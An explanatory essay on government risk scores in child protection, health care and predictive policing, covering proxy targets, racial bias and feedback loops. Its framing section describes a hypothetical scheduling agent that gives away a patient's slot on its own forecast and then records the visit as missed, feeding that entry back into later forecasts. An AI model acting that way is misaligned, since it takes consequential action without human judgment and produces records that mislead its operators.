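# Public-sector risk prediction and what it teaches about AI agents that act on forecasts

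## What are public-sector risk scores, and when does an agent act on its own forecast?

A public-sector risk score is a number that a government agency computes from its records to rank people or families by their estimated chance of a specific future event. Courts, police forces, benefit offices and, since 2016, some child-protection agencies use such scores. The best-known example in child protection is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, consult when deciding whether to investigate a report of suspected child abuse or neglect. The county began using the tool in August 2016, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the first of its kind in child welfare.

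The county wanted a score because its hotline staff could not read and weigh all the information it held on a family. Staff "screen in" a report when they send it for investigation and "screen out" a report when they close it without one. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reported that before 2016, staff screened in nearly half of the lowest-risk reports and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The model assigned these risk levels later, so the comparison partly assumes what it is meant to show. Later outcomes lend it some support. According to the department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), only one percent of the lowest-risk reports that staff screened in led to foster care within two years.

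### One referral, from the call to the court

Suppose a teacher rings the hotline about two brothers who keep arriving at school hungry. The call becomes a referral, which Pennsylvania law places in one of two classes. If the caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, the county must begin an investigation within 24 hours. The other referrals, including this one, mostly concern less severe neglect, and the county decides whether to investigate them. In 2017 the county received 15,768 referrals and had this discretion over 11,751 of them.

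A call screener takes down the teacher's account, checks it, and adds anyone else in the household, perhaps a baby sister and the mother's partner. The screener then looks up each name in the county's data warehouse, which links child-welfare files to records from the jail, juvenile probation, mental health services and other agencies. With one click, the screener runs a model that scores every child in the home from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest). The screen shows only the highest score, so if one brother scores 12 and the other 16, the screener sees 16. If the county has only basic facts about a family, such as age and address, the software produces no score, as happened with about a tenth of referrals in April 2017. The whole process usually takes 30 to 60 minutes.

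The screener recommends whether to screen the referral out, screen it in, or first send someone to see the children, which the county calls a field screen. A supervisor then decides. Between April 2010 and May 2016, before the tool had any influence, staff screened out 52 percent of the referrals over which they had discretion, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

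If the supervisor screens the brothers in, their referral goes to an investigator in a regional office. The investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, may collect medical records, and has 60 days to finish. The investigator never sees the score. The investigator and another supervisor then decide whether to open a case, which can mean regular visits from a social worker or services that the family must accept. The last resort is placement, in which a judge orders a child moved from home into foster care after hearing lawyers for the parents, the children and the county. This can happen during the investigation or long after it. Under the tool's first version, about nine percent of the discretionary referrals that staff screened in led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days.

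Screeners seldom learn how their cases turn out, so they could do the job for years without finding out which of their hunches were right. In *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) note that before the tool arrived, a screener might learn of a mistake only in the rare case where a child died. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped to build the tool.

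### How the score is built

The model, by contrast, is based on thousands of cases whose outcomes the county knows. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* how they built the second version, which the county adopted in late 2018.

They began with 82,211 records, one for each child in each referral, from April 2010 to July 2014, and kept the 45,801 in which staff had screened the child in. To each record they attached 451 predictors drawn from what the county knew on the day of the call, including the family's earlier contacts with child welfare, the allegations, details of the child's birth, and any history of jail or juvenile probation. They also recorded whether the child entered foster care within two years, which is the outcome the model predicts. This outcome is a proxy for abuse and neglect, the county's actual concern.

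The next step was to find weights. A model of this type adds up the predictors, each multiplied by a weight:

s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₅₁x₄₅₁

Here each x is a fact about the case, each b is its weight, and a larger total s means a higher estimated chance of placement. The team chose the weights with LASSO, which minimizes the error on past cases plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, |b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₄₅₁|. A predictor that improves the fit too little to offset its penalty gets a weight of zero. In Allegheny, 126 predictors kept nonzero weights. The team fitted the weights on about 70 percent of the records and held back the rest to test the model on children who were not in the fitting data.

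Finally, the team ranked the records by estimated chance of placement and divided them into 20 equal bands, scored from 1 for the lowest five percent to 20 for the highest. The score is therefore a rank. A score of 20 does not mean twice the chance of placement of a score of 10, and a screener cannot work out either child's chance from the score alone.

### How to tell whether a score is any good

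To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a county scores 1,000 children, flags the 200 with the highest scores, and checks two years later who has entered foster care.

| | Entered foster care | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 140 children whom the county flagged but who never entered care are false positives, and the 40 who entered care without a flag are false negatives. If the county flags more children, it will miss fewer but also flag more who never enter care. No cut-off eliminates both errors unless the ranking is perfect. A false positive can lead to an investigation that a family did not need and the stigma that follows, while a false negative can leave a child without help.

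Ranking accuracy does not depend on the cut-off. The usual measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen child who entered care has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent, and a perfect ranking gives 100 percent. The table has only two levels of risk, flagged and not flagged. If we pair each child who entered care with each child who did not, only the child who entered care is flagged in 51 percent of pairs, and the two tie in 43 percent, so the AUC is about 72 percent.

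Allegheny's real figures are close to that. The second version reached 76 percent overall, with 74 percent for Black children and 77 percent for others. Such figures can easily come out too high, as they did for the first version. Its developers first reported 77 to 78 percent, then found that they had let siblings be split between the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it, so the test children were not really new to the model. The county now gives 70 percent for the version it launched.

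Calibration is a separate property. A model is calibrated if, among the children to whom it assigns a 30 percent chance of placement, about 30 percent enter care. For the table above, calibrated forecasts would be 30 percent for the flagged group (60 of 200) and 5 percent for the rest (40 of 800). A model that gave 60 and 10 percent instead would put the children in the same order and have the same AUC, but every forecast would be twice as high as it should be. That may not matter much to someone who only has to choose which 200 families to visit, but it matters a great deal to anyone who weighs the forecast against the harm an action might do.

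### When a score comes with a default

For most referrals, the Allegheny score only informs the screener, who sees a number such as 9 or 14 and decides how much weight to give it. The county has a special rule for the highest scores. The first version labeled some referrals "mandatory" screen-ins, although supervisors could still close them. The second version replaced this with the high-risk protocol. As the county described it in 2024, the protocol applies when the score is 18 or more and at least one child in the home is under 16. The screener then sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to screen-in. A supervisor who disagrees must override it, and the 2019 rules also called for a written justification.

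A low-risk protocol sets the default decision to screen-out. It now covers scores of 1 to 12 where every child is at least seven. The high-risk default is harder to override. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to close a high-risk referral but not to investigate a low-risk one.

In 2019 the high-risk protocol covered 24 percent of all referrals and the low-risk protocol four percent. The high-risk protocol covers scores of 18 to 20, which by construction belong to only 15 percent of the children's records. Its share of referrals must be higher partly because each referral takes the score of its highest-scoring child, so a large family has more chances to reach 18.

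The same model produces scores of 17 and 18, but they differ in how much effort a person must make to depart from the score. New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) grades the city's own software on this point. It calls a tool informative if employees can use or ignore its output, supervised if it can act but needs an employee's explicit permission, monitored if it acts unless an employee overrides it, and fully autonomous if it acts with no employee involved. By these definitions, an ordinary Allegheny score of 14 is informative. The high-risk protocol comes close to monitored, since the investigation goes ahead unless a supervisor steps in.

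### Who uses such scores now

Automated scores are still uncommon in child protection. About two-thirds of US states use a version of Structured Decision Making, a risk checklist that caseworkers fill in by hand. In December 2025, 21 state and local agencies attended a federal meeting on predictive models. Of the states represented, only California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania had counties with such a model, according to StateScoop, a state-government news site. Oregon's human services department stopped using one algorithm and California's social services department dropped its plans for another, both after concerns about the effect on Black families or on racial equity more broadly.

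Use of risk scores is nonetheless growing in 2026. Between June 2025 and June 2026, Los Angeles County added 16 offices to its risk-score pilot, according to *Report Addendum No.1* (2026) by the county's Department of Children and Family Services. In August 2026 the Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency that oversees child-welfare funding, chose ten jurisdictions to receive about $600,000 each for three-year pilots expected to start on 30 September: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. The head of the agency, Alex Adams, said in StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* that all ten focus on "decision support, not decision making".

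Some grantees plan to use models to sort hotline calls, and others plan to apply them to foster placements or caseworkers' paperwork. In its call for applications, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), the Administration for Children and Families expects every grantee to keep re-examining the model's weights, check whether its risk thresholds suit local conditions, and let staff override those thresholds.

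New York City's child-welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services, has gone furthest in adding risk scores, and reported six algorithmic tools for 2025. The oldest dates from 2018 and estimates, ten days into an investigation, the chance that the agency will substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next two years. The agency opens about 50,000 investigations a year but has the staff to double-check only about 3,000, so it picks those with the highest estimates. Neither the investigators nor the reviewers see the estimates. Another tool helps decide which families get one of 100 housing vouchers. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) objects that the first model counts past contact with the agency as a sign of risk even where investigators found nothing, and that the public has very little oversight of any of the tools.

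### When the forecaster also acts

In all these places, no single party makes the forecast, acts on it and records whether it came true. In Allegheny, researchers under contract built the model that makes the forecast, and a screener and a supervisor decide how to respond to it. An investigator who has not seen the score gathers the facts, and a judge makes the order that is recorded as a placement. The separation is imperfect, because investigators visit only the families the supervisor screened in.

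An AI agent may do all of these. An agent here means an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, with limited human approval of each step. It acts on its own forecast when it estimates how likely an event is, chooses an action because of that estimate, and takes that action before anyone else has judged the case.

Suppose a dental practice lets such an agent manage its calendar and asks it to keep appointments filled. On Tuesday the agent reads that a patient has missed two appointments this year and estimates a 70 percent chance that they will miss Thursday's. It gives the slot to someone on the waiting list and texts the patient to rebook. The patient had meant to come, but on Thursday the agent logs the original appointment as not kept, and it will use that entry in its next forecast about them.

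A receptionist who saw the same 70 percent on a screen could have rung the patient to check. The score would then be informative, like those most Allegheny screeners see. Full automation alone does not make a tool an agent in this sense. New York's guide describes a tool that enrols a resident in a programme whenever a score passes a threshold, but people set both the threshold and the action in advance. The dental agent chose for itself whether to send a reminder, double-book the slot or leave it alone.

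The practice could take record-keeping back from the agent by having the receptionist tick off who arrives. The agent would still make the forecast and act on it, and a patient who got the text on Tuesday would still not be there on Thursday.

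## What do the scores actually predict?

The Allegheny tool's model estimates a child's chance of placement in foster care, but the county's web page describes the score as the likelihood of the child "experiencing harm" within two years. Placement is a proxy outcome, meaning a recorded event that a model predicts in place of what the agency cares about. The county uses this proxy because it has complete records of placements but very patchy records of harm.

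### Why the models do not predict harm itself

Most harm to children happens at home and goes unrecorded. Even violence seldom leaves a medical record. In the survey behind *Medical Treatment Following Victimization in a National Sample of Children and Youth* (2022), 5,187 of 8,503 children had been exposed to violence inside or outside the family, but only 3.4 percent had a medical visit because of it. Babies cannot report harm, and their injuries are not a reliable sign of it. *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse*, which covers infants on the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, reports that 70 percent of those diagnosed with maltreatment had no documented injury before the diagnosis. Neglect, the usual subject of Allegheny's discretionary referrals, may never cause an injury that a doctor would see.

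Medical insurance claims are also poor at separating maltreated children from others. In *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, a model that used only these claims flagged 98.5 percent of the maltreated children aged ten and under, but it also wrongly flagged more than nine in ten of the other children in that age group.

A child's death is nearly always recorded, but deaths are too rare to fit a model to. Allegheny's developers had 45,801 records of screened-in children. About 13 percent of such children entered foster care within two years, which gives roughly 6,000 examples. An event that happened to one child in 500 would give about 90 examples, far fewer than the 451 predictors the developers had to weigh.

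Developers therefore look for an event that is common enough to predict and closely enough related to harm to be worth predicting. For New Zealand, Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein chose a finding by child-protection workers that maltreatment had occurred (*Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*). Allegheny began with two other events.

### Allegheny's two targets, and then one

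The first version of the tool contained two models. The placement model estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if staff screened the referral in. The re-referral model estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if staff screened the referral out. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 49 percent of children in the older records had another report within two years, and 9 percent entered care.

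The screener saw only one number, the highest that either model gave to any child in the home. In an example from Vaithianathan and colleagues, one child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, a sibling scores 7 and 11, and the screen shows 15. The screener had no way to tell whether that meant a substantial risk of foster care or of another phone call.

The county dropped re-referral from the second version for several reasons. Some families attract repeated calls about the same issue, for instance when parents are fighting over custody, so a high score did not necessarily mean serious danger. Initial reports were the most racially disproportionate step in the process, and a model that predicted further reports overrepresented Black children. Screeners found that calls with high re-referral scores often did not seem to warrant investigation. Finally, when the developers compared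 the scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral model added nothing to the placement model.

These are good reasons, but the change had a drawback. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services had defended re-referral as independent of the agency, because people in the community, such as teachers, decide whether to call the hotline again. Without re-referral, the scores predict something closer to serious harm, but also something that depends more on the county's own decisions.

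### Predicting one's own decisions

Because county staff investigate families and bring cases to court, a forecast of foster care placement is partly a forecast of what the county will do. If the county ran short of foster homes and removed fewer children, its recorded outcomes would look better even though no child was safer. If a father beats his son and nobody finds out, the boy is recorded as not having had the bad outcome. A girl whom the county removes is recorded as having had it, even if the removal saved her from injury.

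The county responds that placement is "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge has the final say. This is partly right, since a judge can turn down a weak case. But the judge hears only the cases the county brings, and the county's investigators supply much of the evidence.

In the county's figures, 13 percent of screened-in children entered care within two years, against 5 percent of those whom staff screened out. The screeners may have correctly picked the children in more danger, but some removals may also have happened because an investigator visiting the home saw a problem that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Placement records are compatible with both explanations.

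The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a California comparison between a predictive model and the Structured Decision Making checklist. Of the 7 percent of children whom the model ranked highest, 74.9 percent entered foster care and 33.0 percent had an allegation that the agency substantiated. For an equally large group at the top of the checklist, the figures were 50.3 and 12.8 percent. The model was clearly better at predicting what the child-protection system would do. Testing whether it was also better at finding children in danger would require records from outside that system.

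### Do high scores track injuries?

The tool's developers linked the county's referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. If the score captured only the county's habits, it should have little to do with which children the hospital treats for injuries.

The developers' 2020 analysis covered 47,305 children with a referral between April 2010 and May 2016, and compared the highest-scoring 5 percent with the lowest-scoring half. Among the high scorers, 14.5 per 100 had a hospital or emergency visit for an injury of any kind, against 4.9 per 100 of the low scorers. For injuries hospitals attributed to abuse, the rates were 2.0 and 0.2, and for self-harm and suicide they were 1.0 and 0.1. As a placebo test, the developers also checked visits for cancer, which bad parenting does not cause, and found no link with the score. A link would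 have suggested that the score reflected poor health or heavy hospital use in general.

This is the best evidence that the score carries information about children's safety as well as about the county. But the evidence is about groups, and 98 of every 100 children in the top group had no hospital visit for an abuse injury. The comparison also leaves out the 45 percent of children in between, who must account for many of the hard screening decisions.

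The gap is smaller when the comparison includes everyone. For the second version, Vaithianathan and colleagues reported odds ratios comparing children whose referrals met the high-risk protocol with all other children. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the odds were the same in both groups, so the high-risk label carried no information.

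| Hospital visit after the referral | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abuse injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (placebo) | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

In every row that concerns injury, the label was less informative for Black children than for others. The placebo row, cancer, complicates the developers' conclusion that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only. The cancer figure is compatible with no link for the whole sample, but not for non-Black children (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43). For them, the label was associated with almost as large an increase in the odds of cancer as in the odds of injury. This may be chance, since few children get cancer. It may also mean that part of the link with injuries comes from which families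 use the hospital.

*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) raises another problem: the agency probably steps in once it considers a family high risk. Help that prevents injuries would make the score look less accurate than it is, while a caseworker who insists on a doctor's visit would make it look more accurate.

The hospital's label of "abuse" is a judgment. In a study led by Fereshteh Salimi-Jazi of Stanford, as reported by the medical news outlet MDedge, clinicians recorded suspected abuse more often when the injured child was Black (odds ratio 1.10 after adjustment for other factors). The difference is small, and the figures for injuries of any kind avoid the problem. But a count of injuries would not include the two hungry brothers whose teacher called the hotline.

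### What the accuracy figures leave open

*The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick et al., 2023) comes from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organization that has long criticized such tools. It analyzes almost the same records that the developers used for the second version. Its basic objection is that the tool predicts the agency's future actions. A high AUC therefore shows only that the model predicts those actions well, and a child counted as a "false positive" may still have been in danger at home.

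They then retrained the model without certain kinds of data. Removing everything about juvenile probation barely lowered the AUC, from 0.739 to 0.737, but among families with a juvenile-probation history, it would have cut the share labeled high risk by over 10 percent. In the county's records, 27 percent of referrals of Black households included someone with such a history, compared with 9 percent for other households. The result was similar when they removed facts that a family can never change, such as whether a parent was ever in the county jail, and the AUC was again 0.737.

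So models that predict placement almost equally well can lead investigators to different homes, and someone has to choose between the models on grounds other than accuracy. The developers made that choice by default when they selected predictors to maximize the AUC.

The tool classifies a whole household by its highest-scoring child. In a hypothetical example from the ACLU researchers, a call concerns a five-year-old who scores 5 and has siblings who score 10 and 18. The 18 puts the whole family under the high-risk protocol, even though the child the caller was worried about has a low score. Under this rule, 33 percent of Black households would count as high risk, compared with 20 percent of others. Larger families do not explain the gap, since Black households scored higher on average than other households of the same size. The developers had mostly reported accuracy for individual children,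 which is not how screeners see the scores.

An accurate score would flag more Black children if more of them were in real danger, for instance because their families were poorer, so a gap in flags does not prove that the target is biased. The ACLU could not test this because it had data on placements but not on harm. The developers' own odds ratios are more relevant, because they show that a high-risk label goes with a smaller increase in injuries for Black children. But they don't prove bias either, since the ratio would also be lower if Black children without the label were injured more often.

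### Scores and caseworkers' notes

Caseworkers often describe a family both in ratings on a risk checklist and in written notes. If the two disagree, a model trained on the ratings may be learning from a poor description of the family.

Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, made this comparison for a checklist from Washington State that over 30 states have adopted. They used 2,000 cases whose notes earlier researchers had coded numerically. Where the notes described an unsafe home, the checklist showed "no risk" 31.5 percent of the time. The figure was 27 percent for economic hardship, 25 percent for medical evidence of sexual abuse, and only 3.7 percent for medical neglect. The checklist also erred in the other direction, showing moderate or higher risk in 45 percent of cases where the notes indicated no concern about a child's ability to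 protect themselves.

A sample of 2,000 is large enough to show that mismatches are common but, as the researchers acknowledge, it cannot show which record is right. The same caseworker filled in both and may have had good reason to record different things. For example, a child may have suffered sexual abuse, which counts as high risk on the checklist, while the caseworker writes in the notes that the mother has since made the child safe.

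Saxena's team also looked at which checklist items best predicted the overall risk rating. A parent's "cooperation with agency" was among the strongest predictors, and each step up in concern about it multiplied the odds of a higher-risk classification by about 1.5. Caseworkers supplied both ratings, so the link may reflect danger to the child or how well the parent and caseworker got on, and a model trained on such ratings would treat the two alike.

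Moon and colleagues studied 277 families at an agency in the Midwest that was trying to reunite parents with their children. They tested whether two risk assessments could predict which families would reunite. In one assessment, parents answered questions about their attitudes to child-rearing, and in the other, caseworkers rated how the family functioned. The team trained 14 models on different combinations of these scores and the caseworkers' notes. The best model that used only scores was right 86.4 percent of the time but identified only 16.7 percent of the families that did not reunite. The best model that used only the notes identified 35.7 percent of them.

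These percentages are weaker evidence than they look because they describe so few families. Only 145 families had the parents' assessment, and the team kept 44 of them for testing. Of those, 38 reunited and six did not. A model that predicted reunification every time would also have been right in 38 of 44 cases, or 86.4 percent, so the high accuracy is meaningless. But the 16.7 percent is one family out of six, and it would have been 33 percent if the model had identified one more. The notes-based result is five families out of 14. A standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0 to 64 percent for the scores and from 13 to 65 percent for the notes, so the study cannot show which source is better, or whether either beats guessing.

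The study also provides little evidence about Allegheny, whose developers tested a different kind of model on 13,577 records. Caseworkers recommend reunification and courts decide on it, so the study tests one questionable measure of risk against another.

In a third study, *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) used software to sort 12,391 notes about 462 families into 19 topics. Eight topics concerned procedure, such as court dates, missed visits and the search for services, and only four concerned risks within the family. The researchers argue that the system itself puts families at risk, in ways that a score based on the family's characteristics will miss. This is plausible, but procedure may be overrepresented because they seeded the software with words such as "attorney" and "court", and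 because caseworkers write notes largely to document procedure. The study gives a reason to doubt that the usual predictors are complete, but it does not test any score.

### When a hospital predicted cost instead of illness

Nobody had a good record of the real concern, so none of these studies could compare the proxy with it. Researchers in health care have been able to make that comparison.

Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programs meant to give extra nursing and easier appointments to people with the greatest medical needs. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that predicted how much each patient's care would cost, which is easier to count than medical need. The researchers obtained scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients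 at a large teaching hospital.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, and the software did not use race as a predictor. Yet at the same score, Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic entry into the program, they had 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients. This happened because Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The software correctly predicted lower spending on Black patients, and the hospital treated this as a sign of lower need.

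The researchers estimated the damage by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. In the simulation, the Black share of automatic entrants rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They then trained two models on the same patients' data, one to predict total cost and the other to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top-scoring group under the cost model and 26.7 percent under the illness model. The software's maker later worked with them on a target that combined cost and health, and tested it on about 3.7 million patients. Under the original target, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Under the new target, the difference fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

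The repair was possible because the hospital already had a better measure on file. That measure was still a proxy, since the record includes only chronic conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, and patients with poor access to doctors will have some that are undiagnosed. Child-protection agencies have no comparable records.

### Noisy, biased and self-produced targets

A target can be noisy, it can be biased between groups, or the decision-maker can produce it. A little algebra shows why these faults need different remedies. Suppose the records miss a share m of the children who come to harm, and wrongly mark a share f of those who do not. For a child whose true chance of harm is p, the chance r of a recorded bad outcome is

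r = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f)p

If the miss rate m and the false-positive rate f are the same for everyone, the target is merely noisy. With m at 40 percent and f at 2 percent, a child with a 30 percent chance of harm has a 19.4 percent chance of a recorded bad outcome, and a child with a 20 percent chance of harm has a 13.6 percent chance. The forecasts are too low, but they rank the children correctly, and a model can learn that ranking well with enough data. An agency that only needs a ranking can still use these forecasts.

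Suppose that in another group the records miss 60 percent of the harm. A child there with a 30 percent chance of harm has a recorded chance of 13.4 percent, and so ranks below the child in the first group whose true chance is 20 percent. This is bias between groups, and extra data will only make the model estimate the wrong order more precisely. The health-cost software had this bias. To find it, researchers need a second measure of the real concern to compare with the score within each group.

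When the decision-maker produces the target, m and f depend on how it acts. Suppose a county tells its staff to seek removal less often, and the share of harmed children who never enter care rises from 40 to 70 percent. The recorded chance for our first child falls from 19.4 to 10.4 percent, although the child is in as much danger as before. This can happen even with perfect data and identical treatment of every group. The county would need a record that its own staff do not create, such as the hospital's, or some way to learn what would have happened had it decided differently, to notice the problem.

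## How do past decisions distort the data that scores learn from?

Suppose a county wants to know how families would fare if it left them alone. Its records cover only families that staff have already made decisions about, and those decisions partly caused the recorded outcomes. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this problem decision dependency. An agency that has never used a score has the problem too, because its staff's decisions also affected the outcomes in its records.

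In a feedback loop, scores change decisions, those decisions change the records, and the records change later scores. The second version of Allegheny's tool learned from records that depended on past decisions, but its weights cannot reflect a loop because the last outcomes in its training data date from July 2016, just before screeners saw their first score. A model fitted to newer records would not have that protection. The ten jurisdictions in the new federal pilots may well face this problem, because the government expects them to keep re-examining their models' weights.

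Past decisions can distort a score in four ways. Staff may record harm only where they looked for it. Their help may prevent the harm that would have revealed how much danger a child was in. The event that the model predicts may itself be a decision. Staff may also record a family's contact with the agency, and that record may raise the family's next score.

### Harm that nobody looked for

Two children in equal danger can have very different records, partly because a kindergartner sees a teacher every school day while a child who is still at home may see no outsider for weeks. Benson and Fitzpatrick (2018) measured the effect of time in school using nearly all reports of child maltreatment in the United States over 14 years. They used school calendars and, separately, school-entry laws, under which children born a few days apart can start school a year apart. With both methods, more time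 in school led to more reports by educators, probably because teachers notice harm that would otherwise go unrecorded. *Hospitals, Schools, Police*, from the University of Toronto's Munk School, describes research finding that a child's age and race also strongly affect which institution makes the report.

Police departments choose where to patrol every day, so distortions in their data can compound. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how, using a simple model in which one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each morning someone draws a ball and the officer patrols the district of that color, so nobody learns anything about the other district that day. If the officer finds a crime, the ball goes back into the urn with another of the same color.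 Otherwise, it goes back alone.

If the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, and the number of balls of each color at the start determines how likely each value is. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final split is equally likely. The officer could end up spending four days in five in A even though B has just as much crime.

The result is worse if the rates differ. Suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B 11 percent of the time. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 47.6 percent of their time in A, but in the urn model the officer ends up going to B every day.

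To see why, start with an even split of patrols. A then supplies 47.6 percent of the new records, which is exactly right. If the department responds by sending 47.6 percent of patrols to A, however, A now has both a slightly lower crime rate and slightly fewer patrols, so its share of new records falls to 45.2 percent. If patrols follow that figure, the next share is 42.9 percent. In general, if x is the share of patrols that go to A, and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates, A's share of new records is

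xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

Whenever λ_A is below λ_B, this is smaller than x, however the department splits its patrols between the two districts. A's share therefore keeps falling, to about 9 percent after 24 rounds. The urn changes more slowly because the old balls stay in it, but its long-run result is the same.

Police also record crimes that residents report, which the model treats as independent of where officers go. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, A's final share of patrols is 46.4 percent under Ensign and colleagues' equation, which is close to correct. If B had twice as much crime as A, A would get 27 percent when it should get 33. Runaway drift is therefore mainly a danger for offenses that police discover themselves, such as drug possession.

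The proposed correction is to discard some of the records. If 90 percent of patrols go to district A, the department keeps only 10 percent of the crimes that officers discover there and 90 percent of those they discover in district B. A then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × λ_A and B contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × λ_B, so the remaining records are in the same ratio as the crime rates. The department could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts. It should not apply either correction to residents' reports, since patrol allocation doesn't distort them in this way.

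In simulations based on two areas of Oakland, California, the correct share of patrols for the busier area was 56.7 percent. The uncorrected urn model sent all patrols there, while the corrected one settled near that share. But the correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search more people in one area, the correction will count the extra discoveries as extra crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if recorded crime does not track actual crime. Their model also assumes that patrols never deter crime.

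### The dispute over predictive policing

The company PredPol sold software that ranked small squares of a city by expected crime, using only the type, place and time of past crimes. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland police department's drug-crime records for every day of 2011. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics. By this estimate, people used drugs at similar rates across the city. Yet drug arrests were about 200 times as common around West Oakland and International Boulevard as elsewhere. Most residents of those two areas were non-white and poor. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people.

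That result shows that old arrests affected where the algorithm sent new patrols. To test whether those patrols would create a feedback loop by changing later forecasts, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted squares and the rest of the city then kept growing.

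The health survey may misplace some drug crimes, because people do not always use or sell drugs where they live. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop appears whether or not the estimates of drug use are accurate. It does, but only because it follows from the assumed 20 percent. The news site The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not involve any actual PredPol predictions, and that independent reviews are rare because the companies have not released their raw data.

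Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used data from a field experiment in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a crime analyst picked them on the other days. The officers did not know who or what had picked them. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Inside the boxes, arrests were about twice as common on the algorithm's days, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third (8.5 percent, against 14.9 percent on the analyst's days).

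This is good evidence about arrests on those days, but the design could not detect a feedback loop like the one in the Oakland simulation. The algorithm used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, so the extra arrests never became inputs. The algorithm and the analysts also drew on the same crime history, so if patrols were slowly distorting it, both sets of maps would have been affected. If arrests in these divisions were already biased, an unchanged racial mix would mean the same bias as before. Brantingham and colleagues say their data cannot settle this, and that pessimism may be warranted for software that uses arrests or discretionary offenses.

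Brantingham and Mohler had also helped write the original 2015 paper on the Los Angeles trial. Several of that paper's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*. That stake is a reason to want independent replication, though random assignment limits how far an interested party could bias the result.

A newer simulation suggests that feedback loops are common but not inevitable. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran three systems on crime data from Baltimore. Unequal treatment grew in most scenarios. In the exceptions, recorded crime moved to other neighborhoods during the simulation, and a different racial group received the most police attention at the end than at the start.

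In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) came closer to measuring a feedback loop in a working system. On 20 November 2019, a US jurisdiction of over a million people added home and business burglaries to the crimes its PredPol software used. Officers began receiving a new set of boxes, while the software kept generating the old set in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers received with similar boxes they never saw.

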